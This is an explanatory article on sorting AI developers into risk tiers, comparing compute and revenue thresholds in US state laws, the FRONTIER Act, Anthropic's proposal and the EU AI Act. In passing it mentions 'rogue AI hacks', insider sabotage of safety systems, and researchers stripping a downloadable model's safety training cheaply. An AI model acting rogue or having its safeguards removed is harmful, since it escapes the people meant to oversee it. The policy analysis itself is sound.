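# Ranking AI developers and deployers by risk: indicators, tiers and their limits

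## What does it mean to sort AI organisations into risk tiers?

Risk tiering, in AI policy, means dividing AI organisations into a few groups and giving each group different duties or a different level of official attention. Officials assign each company to a group using a few facts they can measure fairly easily, such as the amount of computing that went into its largest model, rather than studying every company in depth. The practice is spreading. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, counted three states with safety laws for the most advanced ("frontier") AI by August 2026, while Congress was considering its own bills.

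### The basic terms

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. An AI deployer uses an AI system or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Many companies are both. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is only a deployer, unless its engineers substantially retrain the tool. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls the organisation that develops a system a "provider". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six kinds of actor under the Act and the ways an organisation can move between roles.

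An indicator is a measurable fact about an organisation that officials take as a sign of the risk it poses. A threshold is a value of that indicator above which officials treat the organisation differently, and a tier is a group of organisations they treat the same way. The usual indicator so far is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Drawing Lines* (2023), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford CRFM gave an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That estimate puts GPT-4 above the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and below the threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded.

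Income tax works the same way, as Bommasani's 2023 essay points out. Income is the indicator, the bracket edges are thresholds and the brackets are tiers. The analogy is imperfect because a tax office needs to know income itself, while AI regulators use FLOP only as a proxy for something harder to observe.

Risk tiers sort AI organisations by risk, which EU law defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In principle, officials could sort on risk directly. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sketches how this might look for AI systems, where a 1% chance of serious harm might count as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable. But these probabilities are hard to estimate. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts, identified the lack of reliable methods for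 estimating risk as one of the obstacles. So governments mostly measure something else that they hope correlates with risk.

For this reason, meeting an indicator only flags an organisation for a closer look. Bank supervisors have long worked this way. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, applies heightened scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets because the effects of one failing could spread widely, but a bank's size is not evidence that it makes bad loans. Anyone sorting AI organisations into tiers therefore needs to establish which indicators are associated with risk, what can be concluded from a flag about a particular organisation, and how long that conclusion stays true.

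### Why governments tier at all

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that duties should match the risk an organisation poses and should not be so heavy that the organisation lacks the means to comply. A two-person start-up that had to file the same safety documentation as Google might never release a product. Existing thresholds serve both aims by concentrating scrutiny on a few large banks and exempting US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain federal recordkeeping duties.

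Scarce expertise is a more practical reason, and in AI probably the more pressing one. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as small but technically strong, with a British counterpart that has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Offices of this size cannot follow every company that fine-tunes a model.

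Some argue that regulators should concentrate on a few developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms building frontier systems at five to ten, and warns that covering more firms would distract regulators from the most worrying risks. Just before the European Commission's AI Act enforcement powers began, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI advised it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, differed by recipient. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety and security and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models,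 while another covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies.

Tiers also create work, because somebody has to assign each organisation to a tier and move the thresholds as the technology changes. US tax officials adjust tax brackets with a formula based on a price index, but AI regulators have no comparable index. They often lack basic facts too, since most companies do not publish their compute, their risk evaluations or how others use their models, according to Bommasani's 2023 essay. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that nobody can enforce or obey a rule for a category without some way of telling what falls inside it. Letting companies classify themselves is risky. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York, where regulated organisations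 judged for themselves whether the rule covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

### Four families of threshold

*The California Report*, by Bommasani and colleagues, describes four kinds of threshold for distinguishing one developer from another, each with a precedent outside AI. The report came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill.

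| What officials measure | AI example | Precedent elsewhere | When they can first measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the developer | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping US workplace injury logs | Before training |
| Cost of building the model | Training compute, or its price in dollars | US air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate |
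| Properties of the model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact on society | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | After release |

The last column matters because a duty cannot apply until someone can measure its trigger. Suppose a government wants the riskiest developers to screen their training data for material on biological weapons. If it defines "riskiest" by number of users, a developer learns that the duty applies only after its model is on the market, when the training data is already fixed. A compute threshold avoids this problem. The developer budgets its computing before training begins and knows roughly how much it will use, so it can prepare, and the government can intervene before the model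 is finished.

There are partial ways around this. Caputo and colleagues propose that risk managers classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast of its capabilities before training and continuing after deployment. Later rounds can correct a wrong forecast. For thresholds based on use, Bommasani's 2023 essay suggests a grace period between crossing the threshold and having to comply. This is fair to the company, but it doesn't help with a duty that should have shaped the training.

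Officials can get facts such as headcount and compute early, but these describe what goes into a model, and the facts closest to harm, such as what the model can do and who relies on it, arrive late. The EU's platform rules rely on late information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October 2026 the Commission had designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. That status depends on the audience a service already has, and the platform rules do not govern how anyone builds or trains a model.

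An indicator also needs an agreed method of measurement, and outsiders should be able to check it. Independent testers can rerun a risk evaluation, and a data centre operator may be able to confirm how much compute a customer used, but people outside the company may be unable to see the size of a training dataset.

No family of indicators is best on every criterion, so Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing according to purpose. They recommend headcount or revenue for sheltering start-ups, but are wary of generic company-size measures for most other purposes. To stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, they recommend testing whether it can. To watch for disruption across the economy, they recommend looking at how many people depend on the model. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, but disagreed about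 which purpose training compute should serve.

### Organisations, models and uses

Officials choose what to sort separately from what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish rules for models, rules for uses and rules for companies, and call the last of these entity-based regulation. People often confuse the three because a news story about "high-risk AI" can concern any of them.

Leading developers already tier their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI labels models "High capability" if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and how Google DeepMind watches for "Critical Capability Levels" in various domains. The EU's AI Act instead tiers uses. Its high-risk category covers systems such as those that screen job applicants, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models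 under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, but that amendments have delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Two schemes can rank the same organisations differently without either being wrong, because they are designed to assess different harms. Suppose a laboratory has trained an enormous model that so far only its own staff can use, while a recruitment agency runs a small, cheap model to reject job applicants. A scheme that tiers models, or tiers organisations by the models they train, would put the laboratory at the top and give little weight to the agency. A scheme that tiers uses would do the reverse.

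Tiering models and tiering organisations are easy to confuse, because officials often sort organisations by a fact about a model. Under US state laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, one model above a set amount of compute. The distinction matters because some dangers do not come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of secret training methods and insider sabotage of a company's safety systems. Rules written for individual models can miss these dangers. A company-wide tier can cover them, and it also covers the small models that a frontier company builds alongside its largest one.

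Some schemes instead use tiers to decide who may have access to AI. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of system, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use a learning-tier system, even anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use a frontier-tier one. This places part of the burden on users, and a company with products at several levels would have no single tier.

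### Inherent risk and safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk an organisation's activities would pose without its safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. A company could rank highest for inherent risk and still be the most careful in the industry.

A published league table may rank AI companies by their safety practices rather than by the danger they pose. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a panel graded nine companies on practices such as how they assess risk and what their safety frameworks contain. Anthropic came top with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, with Mistral last at 0.33, but these grades don't show that Mistral is the most dangerous of the nine. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which ranked second and third, have both had models set off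 their internal warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as "High capability", and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early alert at Google DeepMind for chemical and biological risk. A company can have both relatively good grades and hazardous capabilities. One reason to expect this is that a developer with weak models has less to guard against.

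Risk managers measure the danger and the defences separately, using key risk indicators for the danger, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack, and key control indicators for the defences. Ideally, a company would pair them and show that a given level of defence reduces a given level of danger to a tolerable residual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on this part of their written frameworks. The median score was 17% and the highest was OpenAI's 28%. No company made the case that its pairings keep residual risk below a stated tolerance.

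Should good safeguards move an organisation into a lower tier? Caputo and colleagues allow this for AI systems. Some mitigations could lower a system's tier, and a system that no mitigation makes acceptable should not be deployed. Toh and Jain mostly reject the idea. Their scheme assesses capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose, and the highest result sets the tier. Proven safety only loosens the conditions within that tier, though a system without such proof may provisionally move up a tier. One reason for their caution is that safeguards can be removed. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had made free to download, for less than $200 of computing.

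Whether a tier should reflect an organisation's safeguards depends on what the tier is for. If it decides whether a company may release a product, it should take safeguards into account. If it decides how closely a regulator examines a company, inherent risk is the better basis, and the regulator should then examine the safeguards. Counting safeguards in the tier itself would be close to circular, because a company would earn lighter examination through safeguards that only an examination can verify. The terminology obscures this choice. Schuett and colleagues caution that some practitioners use "capability threshold" for capabilities alone and others for capabilities together with adequate mitigations.

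### Two meanings of "ranked"

"Ranked indicators" can mean indicators ordered by how informative they are about risk, or organisations ordered by their scores on those indicators. The two are connected because each organisation's score depends on how the indicators are weighted, so changing the weights can reverse the order of the organisations. Suppose company A scores 9 out of 10 on compute and 2 on reach (how many people and businesses depend on its AI), while company B scores 4 and 8. If compute counts for 70% of the total and reach for 30%, A leads by 6.9 to 5.2. With the weights swapped, B leads by 6.8 to 4.1.

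The most important indicator need not be the first one a regulator uses. Toh and Jain list three measures of capability in order of increasing accuracy and cost, starting with training compute, followed by scores on general benchmarks and then tests for dangerous capabilities. They want the dangerous-capability tests to count most in separating their upper two tiers. But a regulator with forty specialists would sensibly start with training compute, which is crude but costs little to measure, and save the expensive tests for organisations with high training compute.

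## How do laws and bills sort AI developers today?

Most AI laws and bills first sort developers by training compute, as a short-staffed regulator would. Those in the United States then apply a financial test to determine how much is required of companies above the compute threshold. California, New York and Illinois have enacted one version of this design, and a more elaborate version is before the US House. The EU sets a lower compute threshold and has no financial test.

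Four invented companies help to compare the schemes. Company A has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had revenue of $300 million last year. Company B trained its model with less compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and had revenue of $8 billion. Company C used as much compute as A, but had revenue of $6 billion and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Company D has never trained a model. It runs a chatbot, built on C's model, with 60 million users in the EU. A, B and C sell general-purpose models in both the US and the EU, and all their revenue comes from AI.

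### The state template

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, set the pattern of sorting companies in two steps. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

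The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law therefore doesn't cover a model that can only design proteins, however much compute was used to train it.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does. A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's very large model appears not to be covered, because a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

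The revenue test includes all revenue from the whole corporate group, so a laboratory with no sales would count as large if its parent were a supermarket chain with revenue of $10 billion. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March does not become large until the following January.

The lower tier's duties are light. Every frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model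 will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

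Companies A and C have models of the same size, but only C has to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. A could release its model in California with a report that doesn't mention this risk. The legislature seems to have been aware of the gap, since it wrote in the statute's findings that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

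California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. Changing the numbers in the definitions still takes a new law.

### New York, Illinois and a failed copy in Utah

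The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The amended version replaced this spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

Company A would have been a large developer under New York's original test, but it is not one under the amended test. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so its training run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 140 million chip-hours and costs about $280 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. However, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

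Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, so the four companies fall into the same tiers in all three states. The duties differ more, because Illinois also requires an audit by an independent third party and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers. It also bars local governments from regulating AI.

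The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same two numbers for compute and revenue. It also added a test based on number of users, which would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader opposing it.

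### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). It grew out of a discussion draft they released in June 2026. The draft copied the states' revenue test, defining large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July the sponsors had replaced that test with one that combines revenue and spending, and had added a third tier.

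The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms the reported figures for the top tier. Both financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
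| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

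(The posted copy prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) has the intended 10²⁶.)

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation. Breaking the registration rules carries a separate fine of $10,000 a day. Registration resembles a licence in one respect, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing that names its main owners.

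There are two kinds of outside review. The annual audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one. A licensed organisation, which a very large developer must retain, judges the framework itself by whether its safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must report at least every six months. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development or use. Such emergency orders can apply to a frontier developer in any tier.

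Developers in the bottom tier would have somewhat more to report under the federal bill than they do in California. The bill treats the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, while California counts it only if it results in death or injury.

Company C is a very large developer, since its $6 billion of revenue and $12 billion of spending both clear the top thresholds. Company A's $300 million of revenue is well above the $50 million minimum, so its tier depends on whether it has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years. Its final training run cost perhaps $280 million, but the bill counts all spending attributable to AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation. With failed runs, experiments and salaries included, A could easily pass $1 billion. It would then have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit,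 neither of which California requires of it.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the spending test in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a way to confine the bill to a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending condition, so a laboratory that raised $20 billion, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework or an audit. An AI company could plausibly operate this way, at least for a few years, if its investors cared more about the next model than about sales.

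The House bill is loosely drafted in two places where it departs from California's wording. The sponsors presumably intended neither change, but both could move companies between tiers. California's definition of an affiliate includes companies under direct or indirect control. The House definition covers only control "through an intermediary", which on a literal reading leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The bill also drops California's condition that the developer itself must have used the compute, so it is less clear that a start-up fine-tuning another company's frontier model is not covered.

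A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures but not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass a law to bring its developer into the scheme.

None of the three tests measures what a system can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to capability, which is a fair account of its aim but not of how the tests work.

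### Where the federal bill stands

The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

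The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targets. The bill described in Trahan's revised summary, released on 19 November, would let more protective state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she had not released the full text by 29 November, so the figures in the July version may change. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

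### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed its own scheme in a policy framework, and an Anthropic draft bill also leaked. The scheme covers developers of very large models who either have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

A company needs to meet only one of the two financial tests, so the scheme covers the laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing, which both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act leave in their lowest tier. The scheme also counts only revenue from AI, so the laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would qualify only if its own research budget or AI sales were big enough, regardless of the chain's grocery sales.

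Company C qualifies on revenue alone, and its spending, which averages $4 billion a year, would probably be enough too. Company A fails the revenue test, so whether it qualifies depends on its research budget. Anthropic's scheme sets the spending threshold at $1 billion in one year, about three times the annual rate required for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which is $1 billion over three years. If Company A spent $400 million a year, it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but would fall outside Anthropic's scheme.

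### An executive order without a threshold

The White House issued an executive order on AI security in 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places shortly before the June discussion draft. The order lets an official choose which models it covers. Unlike a fixed threshold, this allows the official to include a small model that turns out to be dangerous and leave out a large one that is not.

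Companies lose predictability in exchange, because neither A nor C can tell before training whether an official will choose its model. The official must also know enough about each model to choose well, which is hard when most developers publish so little about theirs.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act sorts models into tiers that determine their providers' duties. The lower tier contains all general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested as a rough guide that a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

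The upper tier is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Open-source models are exempt from some of the lower tier's duties unless they are in the upper tier.

A model can enter the upper tier under Article 51 in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, although the provider can contest this. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact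 are equivalent.

For those decisions the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
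- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The annex uses inputs, capability and reach together, which none of the US statutes or bills does. But it doesn't rank or weight its indicators, and it gives no numbers except the figure for business users, so nobody could use it alone to predict how the Commission would treat a particular model. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add to the benchmarks and indicators without new legislation. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, it can both raise and lower a threshold.

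The EU also counts compute more broadly. A recital, a passage explaining how to read the Act, includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. The US texts list the original training run and later modifications but do not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses one large model to generate training data for another could therefore report a higher total under the EU Act than under California's law.

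Companies A, B and C all pass the 10^25 threshold, so their models all fall in the upper tier. Company size does not affect the classification, so A has the same basic duties as C, though it has a twentieth of C's revenue.

### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | A: 2×10^26 FLOP, $300m revenue | B: 3×10^25 FLOP, $8bn revenue | C: 2×10^26 FLOP, $6bn revenue, $12bn spent | D: no model, 60m EU users |
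|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Lower tier | Not covered | Upper tier | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bottom tier, or middle if it spent $1bn in 36 months | Not covered | Top tier | Not covered |
| Anthropic's proposal | Covered only if it spends $1bn a year on AI research | Not covered, if "very large" means above 10^26 | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier | Not covered |
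| 2026 executive order | An official decides | An official decides | An official decides | No model to choose |

The widest disagreement is over Company B, which is in the EU's upper tier but outside the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Its revenue is higher than C's, but the US schemes apply their revenue tests only to companies that have passed the compute threshold. B's model took somewhat more compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. Whether B belongs in a top tier depends on whether a model of that size is still dangerous or B has found a way to get much more out of the same compute. The US thresholds can't show whether either is true, but the EU at least requires B to test its model.

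B's position is also unstable. If it applied another 8 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the same model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26. In the three states, B would then go directly from no duties to the full set, because its revenue is already far above $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could go from nothing to the top tier if it had also spent $10 billion. Such a company has a strong reason to stop training just below the threshold.

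The schemes differ on whether a small company with a very large model, such as Company A, should get lighter treatment. The states give it lighter treatment, the EU classifies A's model exactly as it does C's, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic make the treatment depend on spending.

Company D is outside all the tiers for developers, even though its product has 60 million users. If D's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the duty to have tested the underlying model belongs to C. D could become a provider of that model in the EU by modifying it heavily, but the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. In this case that is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Other EU rules require D to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. D would also exceed the EU platform law's threshold of 45 million users a month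 if its chatbot counts as a platform or search engine.

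## Does access to computing power pick out the riskiest developers?

Computing power can mean training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train one model, or compute access, which is the chips an organisation owns, rents or receives from a parent company and may use for training, experiments or running finished models. An organisation can rank high on one measure and low on the other. A cloud company with a million chips may never have trained a large model, and a laboratory may have trained one on chips it no longer rents.

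President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and also required reports on large computing clusters. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the second requirement depended only on possessing the hardware, regardless of how its owner used it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, puts the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum rate would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The state laws that followed kept the threshold for models but have none for clusters.

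### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. Their case starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as its developer spends more compute on training. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal, and more people will probably rely on it, which makes its failures more harmful.

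Compute thresholds also have practical advantages. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long can work out the total compute. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The total is also known early, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will get a weaker model if it keeps the same methods. And since compute is expensive, a threshold mostly exempts small developers.

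Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. A developer that passes a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the safeguards it needs should depend on the results. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Direct estimates of risk and tests of capability would be better guides, but they are too hard to carry out, or come too late, to serve as the first filter.

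When the paper appeared, developers were improving their models mainly by training them with more compute, and the amount they used was growing about fourfold a year. Filtering developers by their access to compute works well only while using more of it remains the main way to build the most capable models.

### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic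 uses.

In March 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, but nearly two years later, most of the models it releases are still below that threshold.

The effect of a law with a 10^26 threshold depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. In the three states with frontier laws, one training run above the threshold makes the whole company subject to the law, even if it never releases the resulting model. "Most" does not rule out such a run at Anthropic, and its revenue would then put it in the upper tier. But California requires a release report only for a new frontier model, which is one above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have to report on a large model of middling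 ability but not on a smaller model that outperforms it.

Suppose a rival, Company E, never makes the larger run. It trains every model with 9 × 10^25 operations, matches the best models on the market and earns $10 billion a year. It would have no duties under the state laws, while Company A, with a small fraction of the revenue, is in the lower tier. According to a detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

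Real incidents have already fallen outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish blames the 10^26 FLOP training-compute threshold for the failure to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The threshold may be only part of the problem, because California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow.

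One response is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. The lower threshold would cover Company B. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the best-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that leading models use about 10^27. Anthropic's version partly meets the objection, since its financial tests exclude developers with modest AI revenue and research budgets. The regulator's workload is a harder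 problem, because Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, which is a lot for an office with forty safety specialists.

If Sacks's figure is right for other companies and Anthropic is right about itself, models of comparable ability differ more than tenfold in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between compute and capability. Ranking the leading developers by their largest training run would then be a poor way to identify whose models are most capable.

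The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training compute. Cloud companies may be able to, but most laboratories keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, and the public estimates of Anthropic's totals were too high. A regulator relying on those estimates could have wrongly placed Claude models above the threshold.

### Why the link weakened

Developers have found several ways to improve a model without a proportionate increase in training compute. One is to use better algorithms, which get more from each operation. The others change where the computing happens or who does it.

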